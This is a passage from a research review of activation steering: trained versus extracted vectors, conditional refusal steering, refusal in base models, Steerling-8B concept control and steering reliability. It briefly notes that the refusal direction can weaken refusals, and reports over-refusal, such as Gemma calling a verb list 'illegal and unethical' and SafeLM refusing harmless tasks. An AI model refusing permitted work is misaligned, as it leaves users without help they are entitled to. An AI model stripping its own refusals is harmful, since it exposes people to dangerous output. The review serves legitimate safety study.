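The method Gröger and colleagues used to train traits might also produce an assistant without using outputs from a post-trained model. The model they steered wrote the example answers with an instruction in its prompt, and the vectors learned to reproduce those answers without the instruction. Someone could do the same with URIAL, a prompt with three example conversations that makes a base model answer much like an assistant. The base model would write answers with URIAL in its prompt, and the vectors would learn to produce them without it. This would still require gradient descent on outputs. None of the experiments described here tried it.

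### Trained and extracted vectors compared

Gröger and colleagues also compared trained vectors with extracted ones on the nine behaviours. They extracted vectors in three ways: the mean difference, the first principal component of the differences, and the change in activations that example answers in the prompt cause. They added each at every layer or only at the best one, and chose its strength on 200 separate instructions. The scores, averaged over all 18 models, were:

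| Behaviour | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Copy the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Return the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Echo under a condition | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Letter cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Lookup table | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The researchers gave extraction an advantage by picking the best of six extracted versions by its score on the final test, which they didn't do for the trained vectors. But the scoring of French, the pirate and the critic favoured training. It counts how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, minus the same count for the unadapted model, and the answers used for training came from the same source as the references. A good pirate reply that used different words from the reference would score badly.

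A second comparison, on 500 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, avoids that problem. A judge model rated each reply on how strongly the concept appeared, relevance to the instruction and fluency. On a scale from 0 to 2, the trained vectors scored 0.87 overall, LoRA 0.91 and the best extracted vector 0.21. Replies produced with the extracted vector were more relevant to the instruction than those produced with the trained vectors (1.73 against 1.49), mainly because the extracted vector often failed to introduce the concept at all.

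For most of these behaviours, a good vector existed but the usual extraction methods missed it. The weak results of extracted vectors therefore don't show that fixed vectors can't work.

The geometry may explain why they missed it. At every layer, the trained vectors were almost perpendicular to the vectors extracted from examples in the prompt, with median cosines between 0.00 and 0.03 on traits and transformations. But the changes that the two methods caused in the activations grew more alike in the later layers, where the cosine reached about 0.5. One interpretation is that an extracted vector captures how activations look when the behaviour is already happening, while a trained vector only has to make the later layers produce the behaviour and may look nothing like the resulting activations. Gröger and colleagues didn't test this directly.

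### Reasoning with one vector per layer

Sinii and colleagues trained vectors by reinforcement learning instead of on example answers. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem and received a reward for each one whose final answer was correct and set in a box, as the instructions required. The researchers adjusted one vector per layer to make rewarded solutions more likely, and for comparison they trained all the weights in the same way. These are the percentages of correct answers when they trained and tested on the same kind of problem:

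| Model | School problems: before | Vectors | All weights | Competition problems: before | Vectors | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The last model is post-trained, so only the other three rows concern base models. In those rows, the vectors closed 80% to 94% of the gap to full training. On competition problems with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, they did better than full training.

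The near-zero scores before training may understate what the base models can do. Sinii and colleagues measured 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, while Venhoff and colleagues measured 39.1% and 32.3% for the same models on 500 competition problems. The prompts and scoring differed, and the most likely reason for the gap is that the base models seldom put their answers in a box. Even with trained vectors, Llama scored 22.1%, below the 32.3% that Venhoff and colleagues measured without steering.

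Much of the apparent gain in reasoning therefore probably comes from following the instructions for answering more closely. This weakens the claim that vectors unlock reasoning. It is fairly encouraging for making an assistant, though, since base models often have the relevant knowledge but don't give the answer in a usable form. The Qwen 1.5B model did also improve on its higher baseline, from 39.1% to 51.4%.

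### Could training have added the ability?

Sinii and colleagues assume that a steering vector can only amplify what the network already contains, and conclude that the base models could already reason. Gröger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their tasks. If we could rely on this assumption, any assistant that trained vectors produced would already have been in the base model.

A steering vector's success on a task doesn't necessarily show that the base model had already learned the task, because training the vector can add new information. Gröger and colleagues trained vectors on tables that paired keys with randomly chosen answers, which the model couldn't have learned in pretraining. The vectors reproduced 99 of 100 entries in one table, but only 216 of 300 and 115 of 500 in larger ones.

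Two hundred entries could hold much of an assistant's surface behavior, including the model's name, the company that made it and a set of stock refusals. If a steered model correctly outputs its developer's name, that shows only that the vectors can store a few facts.

Testing steering vectors on new inputs shows whether they store new information or draw on abilities the base model already has. When Gröger and colleagues trained vectors on 8 of the 26 keys in a lookup table, the models correctly answered 28% of questions about those keys and 0.1% of questions about the rest. For traits, vectors trained on 8 instructions produced 59% of the full effect on new instructions, and vectors trained on 32 produced 83%. Nearly all of that effect must come from the base model, since the training examples were too few to cover the new instructions.

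Fixed vectors also fail where the base model doesn't compute what a task needs. The researchers invented rules that assign one of three answers to a list of made-up words. Vectors learned the rules based on the first letter or the number of words, with accuracies between 0.70 and 1.00. On a rule based on the number of vowels, their accuracy was 0.36 to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for guessing. A large LoRA reached 0.52 and 0.55 on the vowel rule in two of the models, so changing the weights can add some computation that a vector can't.

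The researchers could predict these failures before training by fitting a simple linear classifier to the unadapted model's activations and checking whether it could read off the right answer. Across 24 combinations of rule and model, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the trained vectors' accuracy. The same check could be useful for an assistant. If a classifier can't tell from a base model's activations whether an answer is complete, a fixed vector probably can't make the model stop at the right moment.

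### When an edit can replace a weight update

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when a change to activations has the same effect as a change to weights. Their argument is easiest to follow for a simple MLP, which computes y = W₂ φ(W₁h) from an activation h, where φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Small changes ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ to the weights change the output by approximately:

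Δy ≈ ΔW₂ φ(W₁h) + W₂ D ΔW₁ h

Here D holds the slope of φ at each neuron. Adding a small vector δ to the activation before the MLP changes the output by approximately:

Δy ≈ W₂ D W₁ δ

This can imitate the ΔW₁ term if δ has the right value, but it has no counterpart to the ΔW₂ term. An edit after the MLP can add any vector, so it can supply both terms. Adila and colleagues recommend editing at the end of each layer, where the edit can also make up for changes in the attention step.

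The right-hand side of the first formula contains h, so the edit that exactly replaces a weight update varies with the input. A fixed vector can match only the average of these edits, which is the shared part that Gröger and colleagues measured. The formulas also hold only for small changes, and a long post-training run may move the weights too far for them to apply.

Changing weights and editing activations differ in some ways even when the changes are small. A layer's output is the sum of its input and what the MLP adds. Changing the MLP's weights can rescale the added part alone, while an edit at the end of the layer acts only on the sum. When the researchers trained both kinds of change together and forced them to work in different directions, the combination sometimes did better than either one alone.

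Their experiments are less favourable to fixed vectors than those of Gröger and colleagues. Across six datasets, one trained vector per layer scored an average of 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, it came within 0.6 points on three sets of commonsense and science questions but was 4.3 points behind on school mathematics. The largest gap was 11.8 points, for Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, a test of long nested calculations.

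The main method in the paper lets the edit depend on the input, through a small trained network at each layer:

h ← h + W₂ φ(W₁h)

In this formula, W₁ and W₂ are small new matrices, separate from the MLP's own weights. The method cut the gap to full fine-tuning on ListOps for Qwen 3 4B from 11.8 points to 3.1, and its average gap was under one point for every model.

Adila and colleagues also used this method for instruction tuning, which is the closest their work comes to building an assistant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 instructions with responses. A judge then compared its replies to 805 new instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, allowing for differences in length. The model trained with activation edits won 11.3% of these comparisons, compared with 11.5% for full fine-tuning and 10.5% for LoRA. The standard errors were about half a point, so the edits and full fine-tuning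 are practically tied.

This suggests that activation edits can achieve most of what light instruction tuning does, if they can vary with the input. The edits used about four million trained numbers, roughly 30 times as many as one vector per layer would need. The researchers didn't run the same test on a fixed vector. They also didn't report the untrained model's score, so it isn't clear how much of the 11% came from the training. Light instruction tuning is a low bar here, since even full fine-tuning on this data produced a weak assistant.

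### Steering named features

Trained vectors are hard to interpret because gradient descent can choose any direction. In the Qwen3 experiment, vectors trained on small datasets resembled the model's representation of the word "user", while those trained on large datasets resembled "assistant" yet produced worse turn endings.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, made the trained edit readable by restricting it to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Their method, FSRL, trains a small network that looks at the activation x at one layer and outputs a list v of features to strengthen or weaken. The autoencoder's decoder turns the list back into a change to the activation:

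x ← x + Decoder(v)

A threshold sets most entries of v to zero, and a typical token had 58 to 95 active ones. The researchers trained the network on pairs of better and worse responses, with all the model's weights frozen. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B in their post-trained versions, so the experiment concerns further tuning of an existing assistant. These are the results for the 9B model, where a lower preference loss means that the model favours the better responses more strongly:

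| | Starting model | Full preference tuning | FSRL | FSRL without style features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss | 6.09 | 2.74 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| School mathematics problems solved | 75.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| Win rate in open-ended replies | 34.7% | – | 0.2% | 5.6% |

FSRL did better than full tuning on the training objective, but the model could no longer solve any mathematics problems, and its replies almost never won comparisons with another model's. Ferrao and colleagues think that the objective drove some features to extreme values because it has no penalty for moving far from the original model. Full preference tuning of the 2B model also cut its mathematics score, from 53.5% to 4.4%, so editing activations isn't the only cause of such damage.

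The edits improved the objective mostly by making responses look like good ones. A language model sorted the features by their descriptions into groups such as style (formatting, lists, punctuation) and alignment (honesty, safety, ethics). Switching off a style feature raised the loss about 37 times as much as switching off an alignment feature in the 2B model, and about 6 times as much in the 9B model. When the researchers retrained without the style features, the 9B model recovered a little, and both models did better on a test of truthfulness.

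Ferrao and colleagues also trained fixed steering vectors on the same objective, but these couldn't lower the preference loss as far as the network that responds to each input. Preference tuning may therefore be harder to capture with a fixed vector than the single tasks and traits that Gröger and colleagues studied. FSRL would be even harder to apply to a base model, since it would have to produce an assistant's replies from features at one layer instead of adjusting replies the model already gives.

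## Can an edited base model refuse harmful requests and still help with the rest?

A style or format can suit every request, but an assistant has to refuse some requests, such as one for a phishing email, and help with others, such as one for a thank-you note. An edit that pushes every activation the same way may therefore be wrong for one kind of request.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, a small post-trained model. With a refusal vector added to its activations, the model declined to write a story that romanticises suicide, but it also declined to name two countries that use the euro.

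A weaker vector doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever its activation's component along the refusal direction is above 5, and consider four requests with invented values:

| Request | Component | After adding 2 | After adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a phishing email | 4 | 6, refuses | 7, refuses |
| Write a story whose hero recites a phishing email in full | 2.5 | 4.5, answers | 5.5, refuses |
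| How do I kill a frozen program? | 3.5 | 5.5, refuses | 6.5, refuses |
| Name two countries that use the euro | 1 | 3, answers | 4, answers |

At strength 2 the model answers a harmful request and refuses a harmless one. Strength 3 fixes the first mistake but not the second, and no other strength gets all four right. If t is the level at which the model refuses, and α is the strength of the edit, the model refuses when:

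r̂·h + α > t, which is the same as r̂·h > t − α

Adding a fixed vector makes a model more inclined to refuse every request, but it can't change which requests the model is most inclined to refuse. If some harmless requests rank above some harmful ones, then at every strength the model will either refuse some harmless requests or answer some harmful ones. This is a simplification, because the later layers also process the shifted activation, but the trade-off shows up in practice. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which disputes that refusal depends on a single direction, used the smallest strength that made a post-trained model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones under a set limit.

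### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones. They recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction, when the model has read the whole request and is about to reply. For each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones.

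Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors. The researchers rejected candidates from the last fifth of the layers, because a vector there might just promote the words that open a refusal. They also rejected any that changed the model's responses to harmless prompts too much. The vector they kept came from layer 12.

Writing out a full reply for every candidate would have been slow, so they estimated refusal from the first token alone. If P is the total probability of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, the score is:

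refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

A probability of 0.9 gives log-odds of about 2.2, and 0.1 gives about −2.2. For the post-trained Gemma models, the only token counted as the start of a refusal was "I", as in "I cannot", but a base model could begin almost any text with "I".

Adding the chosen vector at its own layer and at every token made 13 post-trained models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list present continuous verbs on the grounds that this would be "illegal and unethical". The same direction can also be used to weaken refusals.

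The "refusal direction" is named for its effect in post-trained models. Arditi and colleagues found it by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, and they acknowledge that it may instead represent something like harm or danger. This matters for a base model, which could recognise a harmful request without any tendency to refuse it.

### What base models do with harmful requests

Arditi and colleagues also looked for the refusal direction in base models. They gave harmful and harmless instructions to four post-trained models and their base versions, and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the corresponding post-trained model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the base and post-trained models. They conclude that safety training repurposes a representation that pretraining had already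 produced.

That is good evidence that base models can tell the two kinds of request apart. Other tests show that many base models also refuse harmful requests, though Arditi and colleagues assumed they don't. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their post-trained counterparts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21% of harmful requests and its post-trained version refused 98%. Both almost never refused harmless requests.

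Refusal rates vary even more among newer base models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests, a LLaMA model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%.

The refusal rates also depend on the prompt. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when prompted with its own chat template, so the test that included it used a modified template that labeled the speaker "assistant". This label itself encourages refusal, since a character called an assistant is more likely to refuse to help with a crime than one called an accomplice. The scoring counts stock opening phrases, so it can also miss refusals that are worded differently.

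Some of these refusals probably come from chatbot transcripts or instruction data in the pretraining text, or from filtering of that text. LLaMA 1's refusals are harder to explain this way, because it refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web data predate ChatGPT. Its replies were short and blunt, while its post-trained descendant, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. A likely source of LLaMA 1's refusals is ordinary human writing, in which people often say they can't help because they don't know how.

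The vector extracted from LLaMA 1 itself often produced refusals in which the model claimed not to understand the request or to be incapable of it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. In versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the directions for refusing unsafe requests and for declining unanswerable ones had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The reasons for refusing became more distinct in later layers. If base models are organised in a similar way, a vector could trigger the shared "I can't", and the model would then give whichever reason is more common in its pretraining text. This is a guess, because the paper studied only post-trained models.

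A prompt alone made the base model Pythia 12B refuse harmful requests, without any edit to its activations. The model refused only 13% of them when the prompt labelled the speakers as user and assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, it refused all of them, though in many refusals it claimed it wasn't capable of the task. Nobody reported how it treated harmless requests with that description, so it may have refused those too.

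### Adding the direction to a base model

Adding the refusal direction raised the refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88% in the Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1 base models. This worked whether the direction came from the base model or from its post-trained version, so refusal is one of the few assistant behaviours that an edit can induce under the strict conditions.

But the vector made the base models refuse harmless requests as well. When Du and colleagues added base Llama 3.1 8B's own direction at every token, the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 59%. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a model with that refusal rate would turn away about 58 harmless requests for each harmful one it received.

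The vector from the Llama 3.1 base model also had a weaker effect than the post-trained model's own vector, which made the post-trained model refuse every harmless request. Part of the gap may exist because post-training changes the refusal direction in this model, and part because the base model has a weaker tendency to answer as an assistant.

Unsteered models can over-refuse too. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, whose developers built safety into pretraining, refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate". It also refused to help with an advertisement for diapers because the product was for children. Learning from more examples doesn't guarantee that a model will correctly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

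### Checking the request first

Lee and colleagues address the problem by using one vector to decide whether to add another. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), has a condition vector c, which represents a kind of request, and a behaviour vector v, which produces refusal. The edit is:

h ← h + f(s) α v

s = cos(h, proj_c h)

f(s) = 1 if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, θ is a threshold, and s equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. Suppose c = (3, 4) and θ = 0.8. An activation of (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.89 with c, so the edit adds the refusal vector. An activation of (5, −1) has a cosine of 0.43, so the edit does not change it. Lee and colleagues also apply a nonlinear function to the projection, and at some layers the edit applies when s is below the threshold instead of above it. In Hermes 2 Pro,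 a post-trained version of Llama 3 8B, the edit applies when s at layer 7 falls below 0.048.

To make the behaviour vector, they combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals or of compliant answers, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". They made the condition vector from 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories, written by another model, and 4,050 harmless instructions. For each vector, they centred the activations and took the direction of greatest variation. They then searched for the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold (above or below) that best separated harmful from harmless requests. The model checks the condition once, while processing the prompt, and if the condition is met, it adds the behaviour vector at every later token.

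The test used 450 new harmful requests and 500 new harmless ones. These are the percentages that each model refused, with harmful requests first and harmless ones second:

| Model | Unedited | Refusal vector always on | Refusal vector with condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 Chat 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
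| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |

On average, the condition cut refusals of harmless requests from 85% to 4%, but it also cut refusals of harmful ones from 93% to 84%. These rates are close to those of models with ordinary safety training. On the same requests, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful ones and 2.0% of the harmless ones, and Llama 2 13B Chat refused 88.4% and 3.0%.

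The harmful and harmless requests were probably easy to separate. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the harmful ones from Sorry-Bench, a safety benchmark. The researchers built the condition vector from the same two datasets, so a vector that partly captured their differences in style or topic would do well on this test. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, like the one about killing a frozen program, would be a harder test.

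A model can also answer a request without being helpful. With the condition in place, Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B tried to name two countries that use the euro, but the first one it gave was the European Union. The table counts this as a success because the model didn't refuse.

Lee and colleagues also combined conditions. They built separate vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and wrote rules such as "if the request involves hate speech or legal opinions, refuse". Reversing the test made a model refuse everything except one category, including requests in categories they hadn't used to build the vectors, such as gambling. This worked better when the allowed category was very different from the others. Choosing which edits apply to each request is more promising for an assistant than averaging vectors for different behaviours, but rules that added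 refusal for some topics and removed it for others sometimes interfered with each other.

### Would a condition work in a base model?

Lee and colleagues steered only models that had been through at least supervised fine-tuning, so the models already answered questions in a chat format. Hermes 2 Pro is perhaps the closest to a base model, because it refused only 19.3% of harmful requests before steering, about the same share as the Llama 3.1 base model in Du and colleagues' test. But unlike a base model, it had already learned how to be helpful.

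Base models seem to have the parts needed for a conditional refusal edit, one that triggers refusal only when a request looks harmful. They distinguish harmful from harmless requests in their activations, and their own refusal vectors can make them refuse. Finding the vectors and the threshold requires only labelled requests and a small search over settings, so the edit could meet the strict conditions, and someone could test it on a base model with little effort.

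Even if a conditional edit made the model refuse all harmful requests and only those, it would leave the activations unchanged on harmless ones, so the user would get whatever the unedited base model writes. A second edit would have to make the model answer helpfully, and the two would have to work together. None of the conditional methods described here has been tested in combination with such an edit.

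Later methods make the check more precise but don't remove this obstacle. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the edit to suit each request, and SafeSwitch uses a small classifier to decide when to act. AlphaSteer learns an edit that varies with the activation and is constrained to have almost no effect on harmless requests. *GAPS* (2026) applies the check to each coordinate of the activation separately and changes only those that look more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one.

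Timing could be another difficulty, because a base model may need the refusal vector throughout its reply. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) steers only the first token of the reply to a harmless request, which moves the activation into a region associated with refusal. A post-trained model can continue from that opening, but base models tended to lose a trained trait when the edit stopped before they began writing.

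### Steerling-8B, a base model with named concepts

Developers can build a model with named directions from the start, instead of looking for a direction in a finished model. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, did this with Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). An automated system labelled the pretraining text with more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics such as sports to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. During pretraining, the model learned to predict both the text and the concepts.

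Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The concepts come in after the last layer, just before the model computes token scores. There it rewrites the final activation as a sum:

h = Σ a_c z_c + u + ε

Each z_c is the direction for one named concept, and a_c is how active that concept is. The vector u holds concepts that the model found for itself, and ε is whatever remains. Because the scores are a linear function of h, each concept makes an exact contribution to the score of each token:

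contribution of concept c to token y = a_c (z_c · W_y)

Here W_y is the vector the model uses to score token y. Suppose the concept "explosives" has an activity of 0.8 and z_c · W_y is 2.5 for some token. The concept adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to that token's score, so switching the concept off makes the token about 7.4 times less likely relative to a token the concept doesn't affect.

The edit acts after the main network has finished computing, much like the three rules that Hewitt and colleagues applied to a base model's output. It can change which tokens the model is likely to output, but not how the model processed the request. Madsen and colleagues also warn that a concept may encode information its label doesn't cover. For example, a "sports" concept may also encode gender, in which case suppressing it would affect both.

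Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses the concepts in two ways to make the base model safer. Concept suppression turns down the concepts that are active during a harmful answer. Response steering records the concept activity for a chosen reply, "I cannot help with that", and overwrites the activity for a harmful prompt with it. In one example, the unedited model listed household materials for an explosive device, and the steered model replied that it couldn't help.

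The two techniques together cut the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29% on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. This is one of the strongest safety results for a base model edited without fine-tuning. However, the method depends on a special kind of pretraining, so it can't be applied to an existing base model such as Llama.

Guide Labs says the result exceeds the effect of fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. But the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA 8B base model, not Steerling-8B, so the difference could come from the models, their pretraining or the quality of the examples. To isolate the effect of the edit, Guide Labs would have to fine-tune Steerling-8B on the same examples and test both versions on the same prompts.

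The post also gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts, the most important figure here. Suppression depends partly on the input, because turning down "explosives" has no effect when that concept is inactive, but it could still spoil an answer about mining or the history of a war. Response steering, by contrast, pushes any prompt it is applied to towards the same refusal, and the post doesn't describe a rule for choosing the prompts. If a person or a separate classifier has to choose them, a program that prints a stock refusal would do the same job.

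A lower share of harmful answers also doesn't show that a model refuses well, because suppression could lower it by producing vague or irrelevant replies that help no one. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) notes that steering one concept at a time isn't enough for conversations with several turns, and proposes combining concepts. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an independent study that included Steerling-8B, concludes that methods of this kind can't correct a language model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect.

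According to the technical report by Madsen and colleagues, Guide Labs used concept control with Steerling-8B but also post-trained the model, with separate data and a separate training recipe.

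## How reliable and durable are activation edits?

A conditional refusal edit works only if the refusal vector pushes the model towards refusing each harmful request, not just on average. Studies of steering usually report averages, which can hide prompts on which a vector had no effect or the opposite effect. Some researchers have checked steering prompt by prompt, compared it with simpler methods and looked for side effects. They worked almost entirely with post-trained models, so it isn't clear which findings apply to base models.

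### One vector, opposite effects

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality, opinions and attitudes to risk from AI. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they compared the model's logits (the raw scores it gives tokens before turning them into probabilities) for the two answers:

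m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(opposite answer)

effect of steering = m with the vector − m without it

A negative effect means the vector made the intended answer less likely. For several behaviours, this happened on almost half of the questions.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 of these question sets with Llama 2 7B Chat. They extracted each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. The average effect was positive, but the vectors shifted the logits the wrong way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the easiest behaviours to steer to 50% for the hardest. The model's answer doesn't necessarily change in these cases, since the shift may be small.

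Some of the variation comes from the multiple-choice format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the intended answer so that the vector wouldn't simply represent "A" or "B". Even so, a vector often worked much better when the intended answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between behaviours. More careful wording doesn't seem to help. Braun and colleagues extracted vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions, examples and a filled-in answer. The vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but worked about equally well.

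How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the model. Tan and colleagues ranked behaviours by how easily each of two chat models could be steered towards them, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. The same behaviours may therefore be easy or hard to steer towards in base models, though neither model compared was a base model.

Tan and colleagues also extracted vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. The vectors tended to transfer worse when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. The correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but anyone editing a base model constantly faces this problem, because the vector has to come from texts in which the model acts like an assistant, perhaps because the prompt describes one, and has to work on prompts where the model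 doesn't.

Results on multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to longer replies. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted 36 vectors for writing styles in two post-trained models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone were among the easiest styles to induce in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Many vectors had much less effect on summaries and emails than on short questions, but the researchers scored the summaries and emails with a different judge and scale, which may explain part of the drop.

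The easy styles are mostly ones that chat models already tend to use. A base model has no such tendencies to strengthen, so the styles that are easy for it could be quite different.

### Predicting which vectors will fail

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the activations that predict whether steering will work. The first is how well the individual differences agree. If Δᵢ is the difference between the two activations for question i, and v is the average of these differences, then:

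agreement = average of cos(Δᵢ, v) over all questions

In the toy example from the start, the differences (3, 2), (3, 4) and (3, 6) have cosines of 0.94, 1 and 0.98 with their mean, (3, 4), so the agreement is 0.98. If the differences had been (3, 4), (−3, 4) and (0, −5), their mean would be (0, 1) and the cosines would be 0.8, 0.8 and −1, for an agreement of 0.2. Adding a vector in the direction (0, 1) would then push the third question's activation the wrong way.

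The other property is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the vector, relative to their spread. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the joint paper, measures this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½ (var₊ + var₋))

The means and variances describe the activations' positions along the vector, for texts with the behaviour (+) and without it (−). In the toy example, the means are 5 apart and the typical spread is about 0.9, so d′ is about 5.7 and the groups don't overlap. If d′ were 1 and both groups had bell-shaped distributions, about 31% of activations would lie closer to the other group's mean.

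Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher d′ were associated with larger effects and fewer questions where the effect went the wrong way. Braun attributes this to a single direction sometimes being a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. The number of examples matters less. For most behaviours, a vector computed from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500.

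Both checks need only activations from contrasting texts, so researchers could run them before steering a base model. Low agreement between examples of good assistant replies would suggest that no single vector represents being an assistant. High agreement would be weaker evidence that steering would work, because a base model can represent a distinction clearly without acting on it. In a tool-calling study, Wu and colleagues found more tool-specific features in the smallest Gemma base model (270 million parameters) than in its post-trained version, yet steering the base model was ineffective.

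### Compared with a prompt

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. The concepts are labels of sparse autoencoder features, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method has to make a post-trained Gemma 2 model, with 2 or 9 billion parameters, work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

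score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. This keeps a method from doing well by repeating the name of the bridge. For each concept, the researchers chose the strength of each steering method from 14 options, then tested it on other instructions. For the prompting method, another language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept.

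| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a small trained edit to activations that varies with the input) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained both to detect and to steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Trained vector | 0.026 |

Difference-of-means vectors were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, but were poor at making the model express it. LoReFT leaves the model's weights frozen, so its second place shows that editing activations doesn't by itself make a method weak. The weak methods mostly used directions that researchers had extracted or picked from a dictionary.

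The trained vector ranked last largely because of how it was trained. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report that such a vector scored 0.072 on the 2B model when its strength stayed fixed during training, 0.663 when the strength varied, and 0.736 when gradient descent learned the strength along with the direction. Their best version scored 0.803 on that model, compared with 0.698 for prompting. It also beat prompting on Qwen 2.5 32B (1.102 against 1.060), but not on Gemma 2 9B (0.905 against 1.075).

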